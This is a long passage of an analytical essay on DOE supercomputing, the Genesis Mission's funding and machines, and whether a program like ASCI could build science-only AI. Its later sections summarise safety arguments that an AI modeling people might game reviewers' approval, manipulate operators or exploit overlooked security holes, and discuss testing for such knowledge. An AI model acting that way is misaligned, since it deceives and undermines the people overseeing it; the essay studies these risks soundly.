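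Solstice, a computer planned for Argonne with 100,000 NVIDIA chips, shows how misleading the figures can be. NVIDIA's *Powering the Next American Century* quotes Ian Buck, an NVIDIA vice president, as saying it will run at "5,000 exaflops". That is 50 petaFLOP/s per chip, the 4-bit speed NVIDIA advertises for its Rubin chips. For ordinary double-precision arithmetic, NVIDIA specifies about 33 teraFLOP/s for the same chip, or 3.3 exaFLOP/s for the whole machine. Comparing the 5,000 with El Capitan's measured 1.809 exaFLOP/s would make Solstice seem nearly 2,800 times as fast, but its theoretical peak in double precision is less than twice El Capitan's measured speed.

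On Rubin the 4-bit speed is about 1,500 times the double-precision speed, but the ratio differs from chip to chip, so no single factor converts one to the other. Readers can compare two machines fairly only if both figures refer to the same precision, and preferably to the same program.

### Chips with less double precision

The ratio varies because chip designers choose how to divide the space on a chip, and most of their customers now want chips for AI. NVIDIA's Blackwell chip can do about 40 teraFLOP/s in double precision. For a later version, Blackwell Ultra, NVIDIA raised the 4-bit speed by half and cut the double-precision speed to little more than one teraFLOP/s. The next generation, Rubin, restored most of the double-precision speed. A supplier can therefore cut double precision in one generation of chips and restore it in the next, and laboratories have to work with the chips that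 are available.

DOE can do little about such choices because it is now a small customer. The laboratories were among the most important buyers of the fastest computers in the days of Stretch and the Cray-1. El Capitan cost $600 million, and a weapons laboratory makes a purchase of that size only once every several years. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, a paper from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts industry's investment in new AI data centers at more than $100 billion. If DOE asks for a feature that AI customers don't need, the supplier has two expensive options. It can put the feature on every chip, taking up space that AI customers would rather use for something else, or it can design a separate chip and recover the cost from very few buyers.

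A moderate cut in double-precision speed may do little harm. Slow memory limits many physics codes, such as WarpX on Frontier, to a few percent of a chip's peak speed. A chip with half the double-precision speed and equally fast memory would run such a code about as quickly. AI programs also need fast memory, so simulation benefits when AI companies pay for it. But Blackwell Ultra cut double-precision speed too far for this to hold. A code that uses 3 percent of a 40-teraFLOP/s chip needs 1.2 teraFLOP/s, which is nearly the newer chip's peak.

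Programmers have several ways to get accurate answers from chips built for AI, such as making a rough calculation and then correcting it. Suppose a program has to solve 3x = 10 and can use only 0.33 for one third.

1. It multiplies 10 by 0.33 and gets 3.3.
2. It checks the answer: 3 × 3.3 = 9.9, which is 0.1 too small.
3. It multiplies the 0.1 by 0.33 and adds the result, which gives 3.333.
4. It checks again, finds an error of 0.001, and the next correction gives 3.33333.

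Every round adds two correct digits, although the program never uses a better value for one third. It still needs some high-precision arithmetic to calculate the errors accurately. On a large set of equations, finding the rough solution takes nearly all the work. Aurora was about ten times as fast on a benchmark that allows this method as on ordinary Linpack. But the method can fail on equations where a tiny change in the inputs greatly changes the answer.

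Another approach is emulation, which splits each long number into short pieces. To multiply 1,234 by 5,678, a program can multiply 12 and 34 separately by 56 and 78, shift the four products into place and add them to get 7,006,652. Each multiplication involves only two-digit numbers. NVIDIA says Rubin can reach about 200 teraFLOP/s in double-precision matrix multiplication this way, six times its ordinary double-precision speed. Emulation helps most in programs that multiply large matrices, because the chip uses each number many times after fetching it. It helps much less in a code that fetches a few numbers for each cell, updates them and goes to the next cell.

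Scientists can also replace the slowest part of a simulation with a trained model, as the EXAALT team did for the forces between atoms. The model can run in low precision, but scientists then have to check its accuracy, which they don't have to do when they only rearrange the arithmetic.

DOE can still sometimes persuade a supplier to make a suitable chip. Discovery, a computer planned for Oak Ridge, will use AMD's MI430. In a Reuters report reprinted as IEEE ComSoc's *US Department of Energy forms $1 billion AI supercomputer partnership with AMD*, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, describes the chip as a special variant of the company's AI chips with important features of traditional supercomputing chips. AMD can make the variant fairly cheaply because it shares much of its design with a mass-market product. The arrangement depends on AMD continuing to think the scientific market is worth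 a separate version.

### The warning from the National Academies

The National Academies committee that studied NNSA's future computing in 2023 had expected these difficulties and concluded that business as usual would not be adequate. The big cloud companies were designing chips for their own data centers, and a laboratory could not buy them to install on its own site. The committee also saw a technical and economic risk in DOE's reliance on HPE for all three exascale systems.

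The committee recommended that NNSA write a computing roadmap and have an outside panel review it within a year. The roadmap was to start from the weapons program's needs, set out new ways to design and acquire computers, and consider partnerships with companies that had not traditionally supplied the laboratories. The committee expected AI to supplement physics simulation but not replace it.

This advice was sensible, but it could not restore NNSA's importance as a customer. A roadmap helps a laboratory decide what to ask for, but doesn't give a chip maker with many AI customers waiting a reason to agree. Partnerships might, if the laboratories can offer something other than money, such as scientific data, experienced researchers, or a site with enough electricity. DOE is now trying such partnerships on a large scale, although the first machines are at the open-science laboratories rather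 than the weapons laboratories.

### The Genesis Mission's order and its goal

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025, and put the Department of Energy in charge, according to the department's *Summaries of Participant Breakout Sessions* (2026). The order, as quoted by the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood, told the department to build a platform that would "train scientific foundation models and create AI agents". A foundation model is a large AI model that people can adapt to many tasks, and an agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a series of steps by itself. The order made its incentives for private companies subject to available appropriations, so Congress still had to fund them.

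The program has three main parts, according to the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025):

- the American Science and Security Platform, which is to connect supercomputers, laboratory equipment, AI systems and datasets;
- a list of national challenges, such as cheaper nuclear power and commercial fusion;
- a consortium through which companies and other organizations contribute.

DOE's stated goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, which would require growth of about 7.2 percent a year. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, describes this as a goal the program took on after the order.

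Scientific productivity has no standard measure, so it will be hard to tell whether DOE succeeds. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes the goal slightly differently, as doubling the country's research output. A government can double output by spending twice as much, which would leave productivity unchanged. Counting papers would not help much, because researchers can use AI to write more papers without discovering more. ECP's 50-fold target was imperfect, but outsiders could check whether a team had met it.

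IFP made a similar criticism, pointing out that the Manhattan Project, to which the administration had compared Genesis, had one goal, while Genesis had 26 challenges at the time. DOE's request for research proposals then listed 21 priority areas that only partly matched those challenges. In July 2026 the White House added challenges from other agencies, including pediatric cancer, veterans' health and the reuse of old space data. Some challenges do have usable targets. The nuclear energy target is to deliver reactors in half the time and cut operating costs by more than half.

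### Machines that companies pay for

Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary for science who leads the Genesis Mission, has been especially vocal about the government's shortage of AI supercomputers (Liu, 2026, *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*). DOE announced four large machines in October 2025, a month before the order.

| Machine | Laboratory | Main partners | AI chips | Schedule |
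|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | AMD | AMD MI355X | Planned for 2026 |
| Equinox | Argonne | NVIDIA, Oracle | 10,000 NVIDIA Blackwell | Planned for 2026 |
| Solstice | Argonne | NVIDIA, Oracle | 100,000 NVIDIA, originally Blackwell, now Vera Rubin | To follow Equinox |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD, HPE | AMD MI430 | Delivery in 2028, operation in 2029 |

UChicago News' *Department of Energy announces partnership with Argonne, NVIDIA and Oracle* describes the original plans for the two Argonne machines. NVIDIA later described Equinox as being "stood up".

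For ASCI and the exascale effort, the government paid for the computers and decided how to use them. A DOE official told Reuters that under the new arrangement the department would host the machines, the companies would provide the hardware and capital, and both sides would share the computing power. This suggests that the companies own the hardware, at least at first. Reuters said this arrangement covered both AMD machines, Lux and Discovery, but the Department of Energy (2025) described only Lux as using the new model. Discovery appears to be closer to a traditional purchase. WWT's *Argonne expands nation's AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* describes a similar model for the Argonne machines, with shared investment and computing power.

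The arrangement lets DOE get a large machine without waiting years for Congress to approve the full price. The companies get a site, a connection to the electricity grid and a close relationship with the laboratories. Much depends on how the two sides divide the computing time and who decides when both want the whole machine. A laboratory can reserve all of a computer it has bought for one enormous calculation, but it may have to negotiate to do the same on a shared one.

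A supplier that pays for the hardware also has a stronger claim to choose it. Solstice's change from Blackwell to Vera Rubin shows how closely these machines follow a company's product schedule. In this case the change probably helps DOE, since Rubin is newer and much better at double precision than Blackwell Ultra.

The machines still need public money after the companies install them. Zhang (2026) reports in *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* that the administration requested $1.2 billion for fiscal 2027 to run Lux, Equinox and Solstice, upgrade the laboratories' buildings and power supplies, and support work on quantum computing. Electricity is one reason the operating costs are large. As a rough estimate, if each of Solstice's chips, with its share of the other equipment, draws two kilowatts, the machine will need 200 megawatts, which would cost about $140 million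 a year at eight cents per kilowatt-hour. Solstice would use more than twice as much power as the three exascale computers combined, but only about a fifth as much as Colossus 2.

### New money and old money

Officials have announced several large sums for the Genesis Mission, and they are not all the same kind of money.

| Amount | Source | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| $265 million | 2025 tax and spending law | New money: $150 million for civilian AI research at DOE and $115 million for NNSA |
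| $320 million | DOE | Awards to build the platform, mostly from regular budgets |
| $293 million | DOE | Funding offered to research teams, mostly from regular budgets |
| More than $5 billion | More than 15 federal agencies | Research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and facilities |
| $2.4 billion | 11 companies | AI tools and computing credits |

The amounts overlap, so they can't be added together. According to IFP, some of the $265 million in new money from the 2025 law helped pay for DOE's platform and research awards. Those awards total $613 million, so the new money covered at most 43 percent of them.

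The "more than $5 billion" is mainly money that agencies already had or expected to receive. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee that it would come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). At the same hearing, he acknowledged that overall federal research funding was set to fall in 2027.

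The American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026) lists some of the funding. The Department of Defense was "on track" to commit over $200 million from its 2026 budget and over $1.3 billion from its 2027 budget, which Congress had not yet passed. NASA's administrator estimated that the agency would contribute over $100 million over the next few years. DOE would spend over $250 million on research awards. These amounts total about $1.85 billion, which leaves more than $3 billion spread across the other agencies or not itemized.

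Redirected money can still change what scientists do, for example if an agency pays for a materials experiment designed with AI instead of a conventional one. *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research* (Dahlkamp, 2026) describes the announcement as steering existing research dollars toward AI. But including datasets and facilities makes the total harder to interpret, because an agency can commit a telescope archive that it would have maintained anyway.

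In July 2026 the Department of Energy (DOE, 2026) valued its partners' commitments at more than $800 million. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that 11 companies had promised $2.4 billion by October. Of that, NVIDIA promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. The total is about four times what DOE had offered for the platform and the research teams.

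Most of it is not cash. Google's $40 million, for example, consists of AI tokens (prepaid use of its models) and cloud credits. Microsoft promised $40 million in credits for its Azure cloud over three years and $20 million in engineering and other support, according to *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026). A company probably values such credits at the price it charges customers, but they cost less to provide, particularly if some of its computers would otherwise stand idle. Researchers who learn to work with one company's tools may also become paying customers when the credits run out.

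Through the Genesis Mission credits, companies give DOE scientists access to tools that the scientists could not otherwise afford. But the companies developed these tools for other customers, so scientists have to adapt their work to them. This reverses the arrangement under PathForward, an older set of vendor development contracts, in which DOE paid companies to develop products that suited its codes.

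Burt also reported that the consortium had more than 340 members, which seems to be a mistake. In July DOE counted as members its 17 national laboratories, five NNSA sites and 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies. By November Gil put the number of participating organizations at about 70. Burt's figure matches the 342 institutions taking part in the first research projects, including 157 companies and 142 universities. A university does not join the consortium or commit anything to it when its scientists win a grant.

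Consortium members are expected to contribute computing power, tokens, expertise or other support in return for access to DOE's data, facilities and specialists. IFP thinks this could help federally funded scientists keep up with industry, as long as DOE does not simply hand its data and expertise to companies. The data may be the government's most valuable contribution. Brookhaven National Laboratory started the collection of protein structures that became the Protein Data Bank, which Google DeepMind later used to train AlphaFold, its Nobel Prize-winning model for predicting protein shapes.

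### The argument in Congress

Both houses of Congress rejected the administration's request to redirect $1.2 billion that Congress had approved under President Biden for hydrogen fuel production centers. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed capping Genesis-related work in three DOE offices at about $467.8 million, well under half of the request. Meanwhile, a temporary law kept DOE at its 2026 funding levels until December 11.

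Gil told Wilkinson that the mission was "limited by funding" and could not succeed at the scale he wanted "without Congress making it their own". IFP also favors more money, but only after DOE sets clearer goals and writes a detailed spending plan. ASCI's supporters had an easier case to make in the 1990s because the laboratories could justify their request by the end of nuclear testing and specify a computing speed and a deadline. Genesis uses a more popular technology, but the need for the mission is much vaguer.

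### Commercial models and scientific ones

The Genesis Mission uses both general-purpose commercial models and models trained for particular sciences. The research teams get "advanced AI models and software made available through industry partners", according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google contribute to the consortium, and their general-purpose models can read papers, write software and plan experiments.

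They are not enough by themselves for many of the challenges. IFP concluded from DOE's descriptions that many would need specially built models. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) gives several examples:

- The University of California San Diego will make a database of RNA structures five times as large and use it to train models that could help engineer hardier crops and useful microbes.
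- The University of Washington will build tools to predict and design enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions.
- Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory will lead work on a shared system that designs and runs particle accelerators.

A team can combine general-purpose and specialized models. A general-purpose model might suggest a new enzyme and write the code to analyze it, while a specialized model predicts whether the protein will fold into the right shape. This is convenient, but the team then depends on a commercial general-purpose model that its maker can change or withdraw.

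DOE has the strongest case for training its own model where it has data that companies lack. IFP warns that industry has led in building scientific models, so the government should ask what each new one would add. IFP suggests that the government could add value by releasing the model openly, training scientists in the methods, or using the laboratories' specialized knowledge, among other ways. In August 2026 DOE launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative and invited applications.

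The department called all of this "Super Intelligence", or SI, in its October announcement, after using the term AI in July. The projects are mostly familiar scientific computing, such as a simulation of a fusion device, a search for better chemicals to extract rare-earth elements, and particle-physics calculations of the kind that ECP also supported. They may be excellent research, but the new name is not evidence of how capable the systems are.

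### The complaint about diverted research money

Some scientists fear that the Genesis Mission is growing at the expense of other research. In an article by the science reporter Adrian Cho, one longtime DOE observer warned, "We can't abandon the rest of science". Their immediate worry was a reorganization that created a separate Office of AI and Quantum, perhaps by taking parts of the Office of Science, whose annual budget is about $8.2 billion.

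By November 2026 there were reports that Gil's office was diverting research funds to Genesis. Gil disputed them in an interview (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). He has also presented Genesis as a reason for Congress to provide more money, and said that partnerships help because public funds are limited.

The known sources of the money give the complaint some support. IFP found that most of the first awards were funded from DOE's regular appropriations, including money for work the Office of Science had previously funded, or from the laboratories' discretionary research funds. Relabeling an existing AI project as part of Genesis took no money from other research, but making new awards from a budget that had not grown left DOE with less for something else. The $293 million offered to research teams equals about 3.6 percent of one year's Office of Science budget,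 and DOE will spread the larger awards over three years. Other fields would notice that loss, but Genesis would not be taking over the office.

Many of the awards still pay for fusion, materials or nuclear research by scientists who would have applied for ordinary grants in the same fields, which is a reasonable defense of them. ECP's leaders could have made a similar defense when DOE moved research money into their project, but two of its directors, Kothe and Diachin, later said attention had shifted away from longer-term goals.

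The administration's plans for 2027 threaten other research more than the awards made so far do. Zhang reports that the administration proposed cutting the Office of Science by $1.1 billion, or 13 percent, including a 54 percent cut to biological and environmental research. Within computing research, mathematics and computer science would lose money, while AI, quantum research and large computers would gain. The $1.2 billion proposed for the AI and quantum office would have come from the hydrogen program rather than directly from science, though it is close to the size of the overall cut.

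Liu reports that the budget of the National Science Foundation, which has funded research behind modern AI for decades, would fall from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion. Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under President Biden, welcomed the Genesis awards but worried about pairing them with such a cut, because future advances in AI might come from biologists, mathematicians or cognitive scientists. AI models for science also need new measurements to train on, and many of those come from research funded by ordinary grants.

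### The first year

DOE received more than 5,000 applications for its first research awards and chose 278 in July 2026. Universities lead 168 of these projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. Most are small. DOE had planned first-phase awards of $500,000 to $750,000 and second-phase awards of $6 million to $15 million over three years. The largest project, on nuclear energy, is worth $60 million. In October DOE announced 12 more second-phase awards totaling $159 million and six small ones, and put the first year's total at 297. (The announced batches add up to 296.)

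A selected team has not necessarily been paid. DOE's July announcement stated that the department could still cancel negotiations and withdraw any selection. The number of projects therefore reflects interest and the department's plans, but is not yet much evidence of discoveries. Gil said in October that the second-phase teams had "already demonstrated what is possible", but the announcement described their future work in much more detail than any completed result.

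DOE has made more solid progress in organization. Within a year it has unveiled its platform, recruited partners and chosen research teams, which is quick for a federal program of this size. But Gil told Wilkinson that a "huge amount of effort" was still needed to prepare existing datasets for AI. Measurements from different laboratories may use different units or file formats, or lack a record of how the instrument was set up. People have to correct such problems before a model can learn from the data, and donated computing credits do not replace that work.

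Some of the projects could produce results that outsiders can check. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company, will use its award to build a digital twin of SPARC, its fusion demonstration device. A digital twin is a computer model that engineers keep matched to a real machine. Once SPARC is running, engineers can compare the twin's predictions with how the plasma behaves.

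## How far the model fits AI restricted to science and engineering

The domain-restricted AI that some safety researchers propose would work across science and engineering, unlike the Genesis Mission's small single-task models, but would lack the knowledge of people that the Mission's commercial models have.

### What the proposals would leave out

Kumar and Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) gives the main reasons for restricting AI in this way. Their example is an AI that designs a transit system for a new city. Its owners first try it on invented cities, and the designs look good. If the AI has learned only about transit, this is fairly strong evidence that the designs are good. An AI that has also learned what people approve of may produce designs that look good but work badly.

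Suppose, as an invented example, that half of an AI's designs are good and reviewers approve 90 percent of the good ones. If the AI knows nothing about the reviewers, they might approve only 10 percent of its bad designs. Out of 100 designs, they would approve 45 good ones and 5 bad ones, so an approved design would have a 90 percent chance of being good. If the AI has learned the reviewers' tastes and they approve 60 percent of its bad designs, they would approve 45 good ones and 30 bad ones, and the chance would fall to 60 percent.

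Programming mistakes are another reason to restrict AI to science and engineering. If someone accidentally reverses the goal of an AI built to solve puzzles, it will avoid solving puzzles. The same mistake in an AI built to satisfy human wishes could make it work against those wishes. An AI with a good model of human psychology could also manipulate its operators or guess which security holes they had overlooked. Kumar and Garrabrant did not consider these arguments decisive, and they gave several reasons why a restricted AI would be hard to build and use.

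A 2020 proposal called STEM AI turned the idea into a rough plan. Developers would train a model only on problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and examine its internal workings to make sure it was not modeling anything else. However, such an AI could still design a second AI that isn't limited to science. A science-only AI also couldn't do much to make other AI systems safe, since that requires understanding what people want, so it might speed up dangerous technology without helping anyone control it.

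*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals of its own and would not act in the world. It would explain observations and estimate how likely statements are to be true. It would still study people, because its jobs would include predicting whether another AI's planned action would cause harm. The paper mentions narrow knowledge as a separate way to reduce risk. A company might buy a Scientist AI as a safeguard for its own products, so the commercial case for it is probably stronger than for an AI that knows nothing about customers.

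No government is known to have run a large program to build AI without models of people, so how well the supercomputing programs would serve as a template can only be inferred from their history.

### Rivals that already do physics

The commercial models that would compete with a restricted AI are already very good at physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in fields ranging from fluid flow to gravity. A world expert could solve a typical problem without AI in about a day or less. Five AI agents attempted the problems without human hints, once with web access and once without.

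| Model | Solved with web access | Solved without it | Cost with web access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 49 | 46 | $116 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 46 | 46 | $240 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 34 | 31 | $95 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (DeepSeek) | 27 | 25 | $37 |
| GLM 5.3 (Z.ai) | 21 | 26 | $312 at list price |

Each agent tried each set only once, so differences of a few problems may be due to chance. GPT-6 Astra cost about $2.33 per problem. It seemed to get several more problems wrong until the experts checked and found errors in their own solutions.

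One problem, about a fluid flowing over a flat plate, required an agent to set up a three-dimensional grid, solve the equations of fluid flow numerically and measure the disturbances that formed. GPT-6 Astra did this on a virtual machine with two processors and four gigabytes of memory. The laboratories do the same kind of work on a far larger scale.

Longer tasks are also cheap. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) tests agents on physics research from start to finish, and GPT-6 Astra took an average of 1.7 hours and $27 per task at its highest setting. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol averaged about $5. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If costs kept falling at that rate, a restricted AI that took two years to build would face rivals charging about 1/170 as much for the same performance as when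 the work began.

The problems in TheoPhysEval required known techniques, but Chandra and colleagues point out that working physicists also have to decide what to calculate. As of October 2026, autonomous agents had made no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. In the researchers' experience, agents are not good at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the original proves too hard. When asked for new problems, agents tend to focus on details that physicists find dull.

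A restricted AI probably wouldn't fill this gap. Knowing which problems are interesting depends partly on knowing about physicists, so an AI that knew nothing about people might do worse. Training on published papers wouldn't give it much advantage either. The commercial models did almost as well without the web, which suggests they have memorized much of the literature. It would have a better chance if it were trained on measurements that companies have never seen, such as unpublished records from the national laboratories' instruments.

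### Who would need it

ASCI could replace commercial demand because the weapons laboratories could not do their job without simulation. But general-purpose models can already produce many of the scientific results that a restricted AI might. A restricted AI would differ in its ignorance of people, so the program would need a customer whose work depended on that ignorance.

DOE's Office of Science pays for discoveries, so it may be a less natural home for a scientific AI than it seems. A chemist with one of its grants will use whichever model predicts reactions best, and has little reason to care what else the model can do.

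NNSA is a better candidate. The weapons laboratories have large amounts of data about metals, explosives and plasma, and they keep their classified networks separate from the internet. Their assessments depend on the judgment of a few experts. An AI that gave those experts a persuasive but wrong account of an aging weapon could do great harm, so the argument about independent review applies strongly to NNSA.

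But NNSA could probably meet most of its needs with small models of particular materials. An AI that understood weapons physics would also be dangerous in the wrong hands. Leaving out human psychology makes an AI less able to mislead its users, but it doesn't stop them from asking it to design a bomb or a poison.

The history of ASCI suggests that a government ban can also create a need. Simulation became essential because the government had stopped nuclear tests. If the government barred general-purpose models from some essential work, such as weapons design or research on dangerous germs, the agencies responsible would need a substitute. They would have a reason to keep paying after a failure, as Los Alamos did after IBM's Stretch fell short. If there were no such ban, they could manage without restricted AI, as the Army could without DARPA's robotic vehicle.

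### A requirement without a number

ASCI's planners could work out how fast a computer they needed because they already knew what they wanted to calculate. Nobody can work out in the same way how large an AI model must be to discover a new reactor steel. Planners can expect a larger model to do better, because training with more computing power and data has consistently improved performance, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

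The program could set targets for results, as ECP did, but AI tests go out of date quickly. ECP fixed its plan in 2019 and reported its final results in 2024. A program that chose TheoPhysEval as its target today would have almost nothing left to achieve, because a commercial model has already solved 98 percent of it.

Physical measurements would make better targets. For example, a program might have to predict the strength of 200 new alloys to within 5 percent before anyone made them. The answers could not be in the model's training data, and accurate predictions would be useful to engineers.

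A restricted AI also needs a limit on what it may know about people, and ASCI had no similar requirement. Total ignorance is probably impossible for an AI that reads scientific papers. A looser limit would require someone to decide how much knowledge is dangerous, and there is no accepted way to calculate that. The deadline would also be vague, because nobody can say when general-purpose models might become too dangerous to rely on, whereas ASCI's planners knew roughly when their experienced designers would retire.

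### Keeping a trained model narrow

The weapons laboratories' simulation codes stayed narrow without extra effort, because a program that stores the density, velocity and temperature of each cell has no place to store a fact about human behavior. A trained model, by contrast, learns whatever patterns in its data improve its predictions. To keep it narrow, its developers would have to control the data, and the model's usefulness would depend heavily on how strict they were.

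| Training data | Possible use | What a model could learn about people |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum calculations of the forces between atoms | Simulating a metal, as EXAALT does | Nothing |
| Measured protein structures | Designing enzymes | Something about human bodies, nothing about behavior |
| Computer-generated mathematics and physics problems | General scientific reasoning | A little, from the choice of problems |
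| Scientific papers and software | Planning and interpreting research | How scientists argue, persuade and make mistakes |
| General human writing | Almost anything | A great deal |

The first two kinds of model are cheap and already exist. The safety proposals are mainly about the third and fourth, which might be able to reason across many fields. Kumar and Garrabrant thought that an AI trained in a virtual world would be much less likely to develop models of people than one trained on human text and video. But they warned that even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever designed them.

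Filtering would help, but even a small error rate lets many papers through when the collection is large. Suppose developers start with 20 million scientific papers, 5 percent of which discuss human behavior. A filter that catches 99 percent of these would still miss 10,000. A stricter filter would miss fewer but would also discard useful papers, such as those on the safety of medical equipment or the causes of reactor accidents.

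The finished AI might also be awkward to use. People leave a lot unsaid when they ask for something, and general-purpose models are good at inferring what they mean. A restricted AI would need more complete instructions, which are hard to write. Even in TheoPhysEval, where specialists wrote the questions carefully, two problems turned out not to specify every convention. Scientists could have a general-purpose model translate their requests, but it might pass on information about people along with the physics, and it could misrepresent the restricted AI's answers when translating them back.

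Suppliers would have a reason to train a general-purpose model further, or to use its answers as training data, because these are often the cheapest ways to build a scientific model. Either method could bring in the knowledge that the program was paying to leave out. A contract for restricted AI would need firm minimum requirements, like those for ASC Purple. These would have to include a full list of the training data and the right to inspect it.

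### Checking the science and the restriction

Developers could check a restricted AI's science more easily than the laboratories can check a weapons code. Weapons designers can't add to their record of nuclear tests, but materials scientists can make a new alloy and measure it, and mathematicians can have a computer check a proof. New measurements are particularly valuable because an AI may become more reliable than its examiners, as GPT-6 Astra was on several TheoPhysEval problems.

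Checking that an AI knows little about people is much harder. Testers could ask it 1,000 questions with two possible answers, such as which of two messages a stranger would be more likely to believe. An AI that guessed would get about 500 right and would rarely get more than 532. A higher score would suggest that the AI does know something about people, but a low score would be weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the testers might have asked about the wrong things or in a form the AI couldn't use.

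An AI that passed the tests could also learn about people later. Commercial models can learn a new task from a few examples in a request, and a capable restricted AI might learn much about its users from months of their questions. Its operators would have to limit what it could remember or repeat the tests regularly.

Repeated testing can also let a flawed version pass by luck if developers reject each version that fails and keep trying. If each flawed version has a 5 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. Kumar and Garrabrant recognized this danger but thought it weaker than the danger from an AI that had learned what its examiners liked. A program could reduce the chance of a lucky pass by having outsiders hold back one set of tests until the end.

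The weapons laboratories' M/U ratio can also miss errors, but the laboratories have a record of how often tests surprised the designers. There is no such record for AI systems that were supposed to lack knowledge of people, so examiners would have no good way to tell how often their tests miss something.

### What it would cost

Computing for a leading AI company now costs far more than either of the supercomputing programs did. The table gives each program's average annual cost in 2026 dollars. The company figures are not adjusted for inflation, which makes little difference over two years.

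| Program or company | What the figure covers | Period | Billions of dollars per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI | Whole program | 1996 to 2004 | 1.1 |
| ECP | Software, applications and vendor contracts | 2016 to 2024 | 0.3 |
| ECP and the three exascale computers | Whole effort | 2016 to 2024 | 0.6 |
| MiniMax | Computing for research and development | Late 2024 to late 2025 | 0.14 |
| Z.ai | Computing for research and development | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | 0.22 |
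| OpenAI | Computing for research and development | 2024 | 5 |
| Anthropic | All computing and infrastructure | Third quarter of 2026, as a yearly rate | Nearly 40 |
| OpenAI | All computing, as committed | 2026 | About 50 |

The Anthropic figure comes from Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and Epoch AI also reports OpenAI's commitment for 2026. Both figures include the cost of serving customers, which a restricted AI for a few thousand scientists would mostly avoid. Even so, Anthropic spent about as much on computing in three months as ASCI spent on everything in nine years.

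The research figures come from Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They calculate the cost of a training run like this:

Cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × fraction of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A run of 10^26 operations would perform 100,000 times as many operations as the trillion-cell simulation described earlier, though at lower precision. On chips that peak at 989 teraFLOP/s, run at 25 percent of that speed and cost $2 an hour each, it would need about 112 million chip-hours and cost $225 million.

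According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive training runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023. Cisco's president, Jeetu Patel, gave a much higher estimate of $3 billion to $5 billion for training a leading model, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The two estimates may cover different things. Denain and Wu estimate that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to the final runs for models it released. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and models that were never released. A $500 million run could therefore be part of a $5 billion effort.

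DOE could not match the leaders with a budget like ASCI's. Epoch AI finds that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year. A program that started at ECP's $330 million a year and grew at that rate would need about $14 billion in its fourth year. Congress has never funded civilian computing on that scale, and a fixed baseline like ECP's would be out of date within months.

Staying some way behind the leading developers would cost much less. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that sell general-purpose models, spent $141 million and $216 million on computing for research. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that staff made up 29 to 49 percent of the cost of developing several leading models. If the same shares applied to these two companies, each company's total development cost would be roughly $200 million to $420 million a year. ECP's yearly cost falls in the middle of that range.

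This comparison is probably too optimistic. Companies behind the leaders can copy them. Anthropic has said that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models, and a restricted AI couldn't safely use such material. A restricted AI would also need new scientific data, which can cost more than the computing, just as NNSA's experiments cost more than its computing.

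A model for one scientific task is far cheaper. DOE's larger Genesis awards are $2 million to $5 million a year, and they pay for whole research projects, not just training a model. ECP's yearly budget would cover about 65 to 165 of them. A government that only wanted useful narrow models would therefore not need anything like ASCI. The large sums are for a broad scientific AI, whose usefulness and safety are much less certain.

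### Whether Genesis is restricted

The Genesis Mission is not restricted in the sense that the safety researchers intend. The Department of Energy says the mission aims to use AI for breakthroughs in "energy dominance, discovery science, and national security". This description limits what people will use the AI for, but not what information about people the AI may have. Many of the research teams will also use general-purpose models.

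DOE also wants to connect its AI systems widely, and Darío Gil told Zhang about a vision for an "Internet of Science". Shared access would help many research projects, but a restricted AI would need barriers around its training data and close control over what it could reach.

Some individual projects come close to AI restricted to science and engineering. A model trained only on RNA structures contains no information about how to persuade people, and neither does a simulation of a fusion device. But these systems are narrow because their tasks are narrow, and nobody has to check them for knowledge of human psychology. They therefore don't show whether a broad scientific AI could work without that knowledge.

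DOE could test that by funding a science-only model whose developers published a list of everything in its training data. The Genesis Open Models Initiative would be a reasonable place to do this. Outside researchers could then try to find out what the model had learned about people. This would be a modest addition to the Genesis mission, though it would compete for money with projects more likely to produce results soon.

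### The case for and against

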